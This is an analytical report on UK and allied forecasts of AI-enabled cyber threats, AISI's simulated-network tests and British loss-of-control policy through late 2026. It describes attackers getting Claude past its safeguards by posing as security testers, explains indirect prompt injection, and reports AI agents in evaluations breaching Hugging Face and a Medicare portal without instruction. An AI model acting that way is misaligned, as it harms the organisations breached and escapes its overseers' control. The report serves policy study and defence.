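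Deception ranked high because language models could already write convincing messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. Models could also summarise stolen files quickly, which would help attackers find the valuable ones. The analysts expected attackers to still need human experts to write malicious software, find new flaws and move through a network.

The NCSC thought a model could write malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good examples of exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, and that such data was scarce. It saw a realistic possibility that some highly capable states had collected enough malware to train such a model. It considered more advanced uses of AI "unlikely to be realised before 2025".

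The text and the table don't quite agree about novices. According to the text, any gain in malware and exploits would highly likely be limited to attackers who were already capable. In the table, the least skilled group gets a moderate gain, more than organised criminals get. Perhaps the analysts meant that novices would begin to write simple malware that experts could already produce, but they did not explain the difference.

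The forecast left out attacks on AI systems themselves and assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. Its judgements have different deadlines: "before 2025", "to 2025", eighteen months and two years. As a way to check these judgements, it proposed that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor test because attacks could also multiply during a war or if ransomware became more profitable.

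### The forecast of May 2025

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, predicted that the most significant development would come from finding and exploiting software flaws, an area where the NCSC had earlier expected only limited gains. AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws in systems that owners had not updated. The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks had already shrunk to days. For zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet, the NCSC considered AI highly likely to help skilled attackers who could adapt a model or build their own.

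The NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027. It said skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop" and would automate parts of an attack instead. The 2023 paper also used "unlikely", but it was forecasting the full automation of "computer hacking", not just of advanced attacks, and its deadline was about two years earlier. Because the newer forecast covers a harder task and a later date, the repeated word does not show that official opinion had stayed the same.

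Another judgement was that skilled criminals would highly likely focus on getting round the safeguards of available AI models and commercial penetration-testing tools (which security staff use for authorised attacks on their own systems), and would then offer AI attack tools as a service. This would make novices more capable, again from a low base.

The analysts also predicted a "digital divide". They saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so a large share of systems would almost certainly fall behind. If defences improved late or not at all, they saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers.

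### The espionage campaign of 2025

Six months later Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work human hackers would normally do, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data, and that people intervened only a handful of times in each attempt.

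Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that only a few attempts succeeded, despite a subheading in which the model "infiltrated 30 organizations". Claude also made things up, including passwords, so an operator who relies on its output has a practical reason to keep a person involved.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see how the attackers used its product when outsiders could not. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and told the public that defenders needed such tools. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state "with high confidence". At the time no independent agency had confirmed this, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the disclosure but told Fox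 Business that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the attackers.

If the company's account is right, the case is consistent with the 2023 forecast, since people still made the main decisions. It fits less well with the NCSC's reasoning of 2024. The attackers used a commercial product and did not need a private collection of malware to train a model. They split the operation into steps that looked harmless and told the model that it was doing routine security testing. The NCSC had allowed for something like this. It saw a realistic possibility, meaning less than even odds, that data and expertise would matter less once better models became widely available.

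### AISI's simulated networks

AISI uses two kinds of test to measure how well models attack computer systems. In short tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single target. In cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it has to chain many steps together. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

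AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also completed 73% of the expert-level short tasks; no model had completed any of them before April 2025. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

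With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The results on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", are stronger evidence of improvement, because the newer version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never had. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so models from more than one company could do it.

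AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. The two newest models then beat both trends. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all of those, so the test could no longer measure the limit of their ability. AISI did not claim to know whether these results marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

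The test ranges are easier than most real targets. They have no staff watching for intruders and no software that blocks them, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems on its own, but could not be sure whether it could break into well-defended ones. The tests may also understate what such models can do, because performance was still improving when the model reached AISI's limit on computation.

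### Automated attacks in the autumn of 2026

Evidence from real networks came a few months later. In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free program for automated penetration testing. It has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI reported in a notice of 13 November that attackers had been using the program since at least August. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said the tool let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The most common models on the attackers' own installations were Chinese, especially DeepSeek's cheap "Flash" versions.

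On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, issued an alert about ARTEX and similar tools. It had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the agencies. CISA said the tools "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers but add speed and scale.

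These attacks also give a rough idea of how well automated attacks work outside a simulation. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security company CrowdStrike found that one Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. That success rate of around one in twenty is far below the rates on AISI's ranges, although the group may have used weaker models and some breaches may have gone unnoticed. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who can try hundreds of targets with little effort.

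Defenders often detect the attack because the tools are noisy. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), pointed out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to shut down an important system may take an hour. If he is right, the lack of alarms in AISI's ranges matters less than it seems to, at least for attacks on organisations that respond slowly.

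Reports about breaches of American intelligence and police systems need more caution. In November the New York Times reported that hackers had taken data from a system that several intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* says the newspaper's sources described classified material as safe. On 4 December the newspaper reported that China-linked hackers were probably responsible for this and other breaches, including breaches of networks used by the FBI and CIA, and that they had used ARTEX. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* repeats the report and adds that the significance of the breaches was unclear. The attribution to China-linked hackers rests on unnamed officials. President Trump's response, "We spy on China, they spy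 on us", confirmed none of the details. CISA's alert establishes only that attackers had used such tools against some federal agencies.

### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Term | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: generative AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | People still made the main decisions in Anthropic's case of late 2025 | Held |
| 2023: less-skilled attackers carry out attacks previously beyond them | Almost certain | The FBI reported this of ARTEX users | Right, though the clearest evidence came after 2025 |
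| 2024: more attacks, with greater impact, within two years | Almost certain | AI-assisted attacks increased; nobody knows how many would have happened anyway | Probably right, but untested |
| 2024: to 2025, AI improves existing methods of attack | None given | CISA still described the tools this way in November 2026 | Held |
| 2024: more advanced uses arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | No model could do AISI's expert tasks until April 2025 | Held |
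| 2024: AI gives little or no help in spreading through networks | None given | Models took over AISI's simulated network about three months after the forecast period | Soon out of date |
| 2025: AI attack tools reach more states and groups | Highly likely | Copies of ARTEX spread among spies and criminals | Right |
| 2025: skilled criminals get round safeguards and repurpose testing tools | Highly likely | ARTEX began as a testing tool, and a commercial version followed | Right, and specific |
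| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 | Unlikely | Models completed simulated attacks alone; real attackers needed little expertise | Open, but the odds now look too low |
| 2025: critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Incidents at infrastructure organisations, but no comparison over time | Not yet gradable |

The judgement on full automation held whether "by 2025" meant the start or the end of that year. Models were still poor at hard tasks at the start, and the best-documented case near the end still involved people. This outcome is equally consistent with a forecast of 25–35% and one of 5%. In early 2026, the second annual International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and which drew on more than 100 experts, still found that AI could not carry out attacks entirely on its own, according to Briefly's *AI agents can't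 pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*. AISI's results in April superseded that finding for weakly defended simulated networks.

Whether the later judgement was right depends on what "advanced" means, which the NCSC did not define. ARTEX mostly tries known flaws that the owner has not fixed, and it generates a lot of detectable activity. If an advanced attack has to be stealthy or use a new flaw, a typical ARTEX intrusion doesn't count. The accompanying claim that skilled people would have to stay involved has held up less well, since the FBI described operators with very little skill. The same forecast made in December 2026 would need a probability higher than 25–35%.

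British officials almost always predicted the direction of change correctly but usually underestimated its pace. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said of AISI's tests that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected", in remarks that longform.social reposted. The error came partly from the NCSC's emphasis on training data, which led its analysts to expect advanced uses mainly from states with large malware collections. But general-purpose models improved so much that attackers could use those models' abilities instead. The analysts were best at predicting how criminals would behave, perhaps because that depends less on what the next model can do.

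However, several of the correct forecasts gave only the direction of change. Only the judgements about automation and advanced uses had a real chance of being wrong, and there are too few of them to test the analysts fairly.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning to business leaders. Two of its six signatories are from US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the other four head their countries' national cyber security centres. All except CISA's acting director work within signals intelligence agencies, so they could have drawn on secret reporting, but CyberScoop observed that the statement does not cite any.

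In the statement's central passage, the signatories predicted that frontier models would "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence, and they added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Richard Horne signed for the NCSC, which had published forecasts with carefully assigned probabilities thirteen months earlier. The statement cannot be graded in the same way as those forecasts, because the signatories did not identify the expectations or explain what would count as a transformation, and they used no term from the yardstick.

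The vagueness affected how people read it. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available to the public within the year. That is a reasonable guess at their meaning, but the agencies made no such prediction in the text. Nearer the end, they wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", which is a weaker claim with better support. Between one November and the following February, AISI had nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time, and new models had then improved faster than the revised estimate implied.

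Some public evidence also supports the stronger reading. AISI compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision. The leading open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If that gap persisted, open-weight models as capable as the one AISI tested in April would be available between August and November.

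The ARTEX attacks began within that window, but most of the attackers used cheap models, which they chose partly because these models did not refuse requests framed as penetration testing. The autumn's incidents show that a good tool can make a modest model dangerous, but they provide little evidence about whether the most advanced models had spread.

Despite the urgent opening, the recommendations are quite ordinary. The agencies told leaders to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach important systems, and rehearse for incidents. They admitted that these actions "are not new", and also urged organisations to use AI for defence. The advice suits the danger reasonably well, because attackers who rely on known flaws fail against patched systems. CISA repeated much of it in November, and Switzerland's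 cyber agency added regular penetration tests, according to Help Net Security.

Roth thought the basics were still necessary but no longer enough. He argued that when skilled attackers were scarce, small or obscure organisations could expect only crude automated scans. But AI agents can closely examine everyone's forgotten websites and old software, so he recommended withdrawing services that people do not really need. This goes further than the first of the agencies' five actions and gives up more, since some of those services are useful. Officials have warned that faster updating could itself cause outages if fixes for the flaws AI finds are rushed, as the Hindustan Times noted.

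The statement uses some of the language of securitisation, but the agencies asked their audience to improve routine security practices and did not seek emergency powers. The exceptional measures of that period were American restrictions on specific models, which KEYT described as among the most far-reaching actions any government had taken over an AI model.

### How AI endangers critical infrastructure

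Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, communications and finance. Much of it depends on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In its 2024 guidelines for operators, the US Department of Homeland Security divided AI-related dangers into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of those systems.

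The NCSC's forecasts mostly cover attacks that use AI. AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Anthropic's model failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI warned against taking comfort from the result because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack a month later. Cooling Tower, like AISI's other range, had no defenders.

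In the second category, the AI system is the target, and the attacker may not need to use AI at all. Suppose a water company uses an AI assistant to read maintenance reports and adjust the pumps. An attacker could hide an instruction in a report, and the assistant might follow it as though it came from the company. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The NCSC stated in 2025 that attackers could already use it to get into wider systems, and that companies were increasingly connecting AI to operational technology. It judged that attackers would almost certainly exploit this connection.

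Design failures involve no attacker. For instance, an electricity network might rely on a program that learned to forecast demand from mild winters, and then generate too little power in a severe one. Under the British definitions, such a failure is a risk but not a threat, so an agency that studies hostile actors may miss it.

The distinction is useful because each danger requires a different response. Faster updates help against attackers who use AI, but they don't fix a badly trained forecasting program, which needs testing and a human operator who can take over. The categories overlap, since careless design often makes an AI system easier to attack.

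Later guidance has concentrated on industrial systems. On 3 December 2025 the NSA, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies issued joint principles for integrating AI securely into operational technology. On 8 October 2026 the NSA published advice on applying "zero trust" to the same systems, which means that a network keeps checking users and devices once they are inside instead of relying on a strong outer barrier. The NSA acknowledged that technical limitations make this difficult in industrial settings. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies had already noted that operational systems often have long update cycles, so the systems where a successful attack could do the most physical damage are also among the slowest to fix.

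### The encryption statements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, some news reports said American agencies had warned of a "significant threat" to encryption, while others said they had denied an "immediate and widespread threat". The phrases come from two different texts. The NSA issued the first alone, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President, issued the second jointly with the NSA and CISA.

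In the joint statement, the agencies confirmed that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, they judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", as ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes them. This rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It leaves room for one that is immediate for a few systems, or widespread but some years away. The agencies also wrote that the new abilities had "real implications" for cryptography, and they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to acquire them. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that they did not identify the affected cryptography or set a timetable. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI.)

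The NSA's advisory was for the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle matters such as intelligence and military command. It described the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", as a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. This assessment covers AI and quantum computing together. Sufficiently powerful quantum computers could break much of today's encryption.

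ITPro presented the texts as a disagreement between the government and "its own NSA", although the NSA had signed both. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave the magazine a better explanation. He said the texts address different questions, one about whether attackers can now break well-built encryption on a large scale and the other about information that must stay secret for decades. In "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, an adversary copies encrypted messages today and waits for the means to read them. The NSA said that adversaries were already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Such attacks may endanger secrets like the identity of a long-serving agent, but not messages that matter for only a week.

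Both texts followed research that Anthropic carried out with unreleased Claude models and published on 30 November. The main result concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new "post-quantum" standards, which mathematicians designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic described an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. At realistic key lengths, the algorithm is far slower than existing methods.

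ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's own assessment that the result had no practical consequences for current security. But the result lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type of mathematics on which both standards are based. Three companion papers raised its confidence in a related type, unstructured lattices. The joint statement does not name the cryptography it concerns, so it is unclear whether the agencies had these papers in mind, other disclosures, or both.

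The government was thus urging people to move quickly to algorithms that new research had just made look slightly weaker. The advice still makes sense, because quantum computers are expected to break the older methods, and Anthropic continued to rate the two standards among the strongest available. Anthropic joined seven other companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, in supporting the move. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA also wants new equipment to have enough processing power and memory for its owners to replace the algorithms again later, which matters more if the doubts about lattices grow.

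## Loss of control as an official risk, 2025–2026

Loss of control needs no attacker, unlike the threats in the cyber forecasts, and governments have found it much harder to fit into their plans. In 2023 British officials called its catastrophic form hypothetical and hotly disputed. By November 2026 the Prime Minister was telling a parliamentary committee that AI might develop faster than people could control it. Planning for an emergency involves making a department responsible for it, describing what would happen, estimating its likelihood and rehearsing the response. The UK had made only a small start on this for loss of control by the end of 2026.

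### The renamed institute

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Its remit would no longer include bias or freedom of speech. The institute would keep studying the risks of chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle argued that the institute should concentrate on the most serious dangers, and presented this as part of the government's plan for economic growth. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the effects of AI on society, objected to dropping bias from the remit. The objection has some force, because biased systems were already affecting decisions about people, while AI-assisted biological weapons were still only predicted.

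The institute dropped bias from its remit when it took its new name, but it kept loss of control, and its work on that changed much less. It went on studying whether models act outside their instructions, even though Kyle's examples all involved a person misusing a model and the word "security" usually suggests an adversary. In 2026 the Prime Minister relied on the institute's view when he warned about control.

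### The *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 2025

Officials had pointed out in 2023 that people could lose control of AI gradually, so the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 was an obvious place to discuss the subject. Its four-page chapter on AI concentrates on frontier models. It covers biased outputs, corrupted training data, privacy, disinformation, cyber attack, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. It also covers lost jobs and the resulting loss of income tax, inequality between countries, energy use and the market power of a few large companies.

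The chapter never uses the phrase "loss of control" or describes an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The closest wording is in its definition of the risk, where officials mention advances "outpacing safety measures". That could mean that nobody would be able to correct a powerful system, or equally that filters against harmful content are out of date. Elsewhere, officials nearly always attribute the harm to a person, a company or a state. In their diagram linking AI to other risks, the note on weapons reads "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons", which assumes a user. Even their warning about an AI arms race ends with the difficulty of reaching global agreement on managing "misuse".

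The chapter cites the Government Office for Science's 2023 paper on future risks, which discusses systems that defeat attempts to correct them or switch them off. It cites the paper only for the point that AI can generate content, pass exams and create images.

They also cite the *National Security Strategy 2025* as highlighting both huge opportunities and "serious and novel security risks" from AI. "Novel" goes further than the 2023 judgement that generative AI would mostly amplify existing risks, and loss of control would be the natural example of a novel one. Yet departments already knew about most of the dangers in the chapter. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) summarises the strategy's general division of risks, which may be non-malicious, such as accidents and natural hazards, or may come from "malign actors who seek to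 do us harm". An AI agent that breaks into a computer to finish its task doesn't fit easily into either category.

The omission matters in practice because the UK government says departments updating the register must consider the chronic risks "set out in the Chronic Risks Analysis". A department that follows this instruction will consider AI-enabled crime and disinformation, but nothing in the chapter prompts it to ask what would happen if an AI system in a hospital or power company stopped responding to its operators. Ministers have promised a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

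### The minister's answer of February 2026

On 20 February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied five days later without saying yes or no. He wrote that officials kept all the register's risks under review, and that the AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios".

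So the government had written such scenarios down, and one department was responsible for them. But Jarvis did not reveal how many scenarios there were, what happened in them or whether anyone had estimated their likelihood. Emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations use the National Risk Register to prepare, and they cannot prepare for a scenario they have not seen.

DSIT received related questions on the same day. One asked how adequate the current risk modelling for frontier AI was. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that AISI's role was to make the evaluation of AI risk "more scientifically rigorous and reliable", but did not say how good the modelling was. In reply to another question, he wrote that the government was preparing for emerging risks, including the possibility of "very rapid progress" with transformative effects on society and national security.

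### The register of July 2026

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. The seven risks it added did not include loss of control.

The two official accounts of the additions do not quite match. In its guide to the register, the UK government describes new entries on:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
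- "digital resilience failure", meaning a mass IT outage
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* also counts seven new risks, but it includes a cyber attack on police systems, which is not in the guide's list. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, from BCI, a professional body for business continuity managers, gives totals of 89 risks in 2025 and 95 in 2026. Officials had removed one entry, on Russian gas supplies, so these totals imply seven additions. Officials may have counted the police scenario as part of a wider entry, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

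The table shows the scores for the digital scenarios. The scores for the three cyber attacks come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, and those for the other two scenarios come from the grid in the official guide.

| New scenario | What happens | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers disrupt one or more shared data centres and steal data; services take days or weeks to recover, and some information takes years to restore | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
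| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Destructive software leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems; recovery takes up to several months | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Police lose access to intelligence and investigations suffer; the worst effects last days, the disruption months | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | Accident or system failure on a national scale | 5–25% in five years | Significant |
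| Digital resilience failure | An outage affects communications, emergency services, transport and finance | 5–25% in five years | Significant |

In the cyber scenarios, a "moderate" impact covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. For the IT outage, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges presumably reflect the uncertainty lines around the plotted score, so officials evidently published a score they knew was very rough.

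The guide still treats AI as a chronic risk that can make acute ones worse. Officials "continue to monitor" its effects on the risks in the register, and give the example of AI automating cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The Cabinet Office published its implementation report on the same day. Its paragraph on AI covers jobs, cyber attacks on supply chains, and deepfakes that could divide communities. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, said that AI offered criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reported that he had complained, while in opposition, that that year's register barely mentioned AI. The register he presented covered AI more, mostly as a tool for people to misuse.

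The 2026 grid rates cyber attacks on infrastructure as moderate in impact, with a 5–25% chance of happening, the same rating as in the 2023 grid. In the meantime, models had gone from giving hackers limited help to taking over AISI's simulated networks. Officials may well have increased their estimate, because even a rise from 6% to 24% would stay within the same band. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether AI had changed the danger.

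### Five scenarios for 2030

On 15 June, a month before the register, the government published a much franker text, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Produced with help from AISI and DSIT, it updates scenarios that the Office first developed in 2023. It again describes five possible futures and uses largely the same method, but adds the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty.

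| Scenario | AI's ability by 2030 | Security and human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | International standards keep systems mostly secure, and people stay involved in most tasks |
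| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Employers push people out of most tasks |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems, whose aims differ from what their developers intended, pose severe risks while rivals race ahead and neglect safety |

Take-Off is the only scenario centred on misaligned systems, but one of the Office's key findings is that "AI systems operating outside human control" could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. The Office also states that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". In 2023 it had said only that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. The new wording is bolder, although "could" and "potentially" still commit officials to very little. The condition "without government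 intervention" also matters, because the scenarios leave out any action by the UK government. The Office did not estimate how likely any scenario was, and it said the text was not a statement of policy.

The scenarios also place control within a broader category, where it is easy to overlook. The Office treats whether AI will remain controllable and how well malicious people will exploit it as a single uncertainty. It used to call this "safety" and now calls it "security", the same change Kyle had made to the institute's name. A future with controllable AI and rampant crime could therefore get the same security score as one with uncontrollable AI and little crime.

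The Transformation Economy scenario is particularly odd because its chart shows security as one of its strengths, even though people have left most of the work to machines. In the 2023 discussion paper, gradual loss of control began in much the same way, with people delegating decisions that they later found hard to take back. The security score makes sense if it measures whether systems follow instructions, but it doesn't measure whether society could still reverse its reliance on them.

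The Office hopes that departments will use the scenarios as a "shared baseline" when they test their policies. If they do, many officials will have to think about misaligned systems for the first time, which is useful. But a department can run a workshop on the Take-Off scenario and still use a risk register that lists no such risk.

### The incidents of 2026

The register was out of date within days. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 July to 13 July, the day before the register came out. The agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, and nobody had told them to attack the company. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that they gained access to Hugging Face's production database, and that four versions of Anthropic's Claude had also breached other organisations'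 systems.

AISI saw similar behaviour in tests. In July 2026 it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. That rate is useful for comparing models under the same conditions. It is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where their tasks, permissions and supervision differ, and an even poorer guide to the chance of a national emergency.

Then an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary hearing followed. According to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, the Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider compromise. The damage seems to have been small, but these statements do not address whether the people responsible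 for the agent could have stopped it in time, which matters more for assessing loss of control.

These cases meet only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against the intentions of the people responsible for them, but loss of control also requires that those people cannot readily stop or correct the system. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after it found on 20 July that they had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, which had ended a week earlier. Being able to switch off an agent gives little protection if nobody knows that it needs switching off, so the episode comes closer to loss of control than the eventual containment suggests.

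The British government responded on 12 October. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems and to examine stronger legal protections. The government would also extend two pilot schemes in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its systems, and officials would study how to identify and report near misses. Narayan told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

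Narayan drew a lesson about defence from the Australian case. "It seems likely, if not inevitable, that our own cyber defences will be breached," he said, according to Eastern Eye. ITPro reported this as a prediction of "a major cyber attack" like the Australian one, which makes a small breach by a wayward agent sound like the work of an enemy. Narayan had encouraged that reading by naming Jarvis as the leader of a programme against cyber attacks and describing a coming National Cyber Action Plan. Those measures protect organisations that an agent might enter, but do little to keep the agent under control.

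Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and that it might apply only to the victims. Her description matches the published wording. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say when.

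### Burnham's warning

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham described AISI's view to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The institute thought, but was not certain, that AI might improve too fast for people to supervise and control if development continued as it was. Burnham was especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. He said this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

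No British head of government had put loss of control so near the centre of policy. In 2023, Sunak had called it the most unlikely case and told people not to lose sleep over it. Burnham said the world was at a "tipping point" and wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists the four guardrails he proposed. One is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good purposes.

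The evidence he offered was weaker than his warning. According to ITPro, his comments drew on AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone was doubling. A model that can work for longer without help could do more damage if it escaped control, but the trend does not show that it is more likely to escape. Evidence of that would have to come from repeating tests like AISI's 122 runs on successive models.

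Burnham also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The department had taken some services offline, and the authorities had not yet identified the attackers. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Both facts concern misuse rather than loss of control, but news reports of the hearing placed them beside the warning about control. Readers could easily have concluded that an AI system had attacked the department by itself.

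The measures the press reported from October and November did not include a new entry in the register or a revised *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Burnham's tipping point would put the danger well within the five years over which officials assess accidents, so either the register's treatment of AI was inadequate or his language was too strong. Officials can reasonably reply that a Prime Minister may call for an international agreement before anyone knows enough to write a planning scenario. That reply would be more convincing if DSIT published some of the scenarios it already has.

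### Whether to score a loss-of-control scenario

Adding loss of control to the register would require a reasonable worst-case scenario, a likelihood and an impact score. The most obvious difficulty, as with other AI disasters, is the lack of a base rate. Nobody knows how many AI agents are at work or how often they exceed their instructions. Any percentage would be an expert's guess, but it would appear on the grid in the same form as the much better-founded figure for river flooding.

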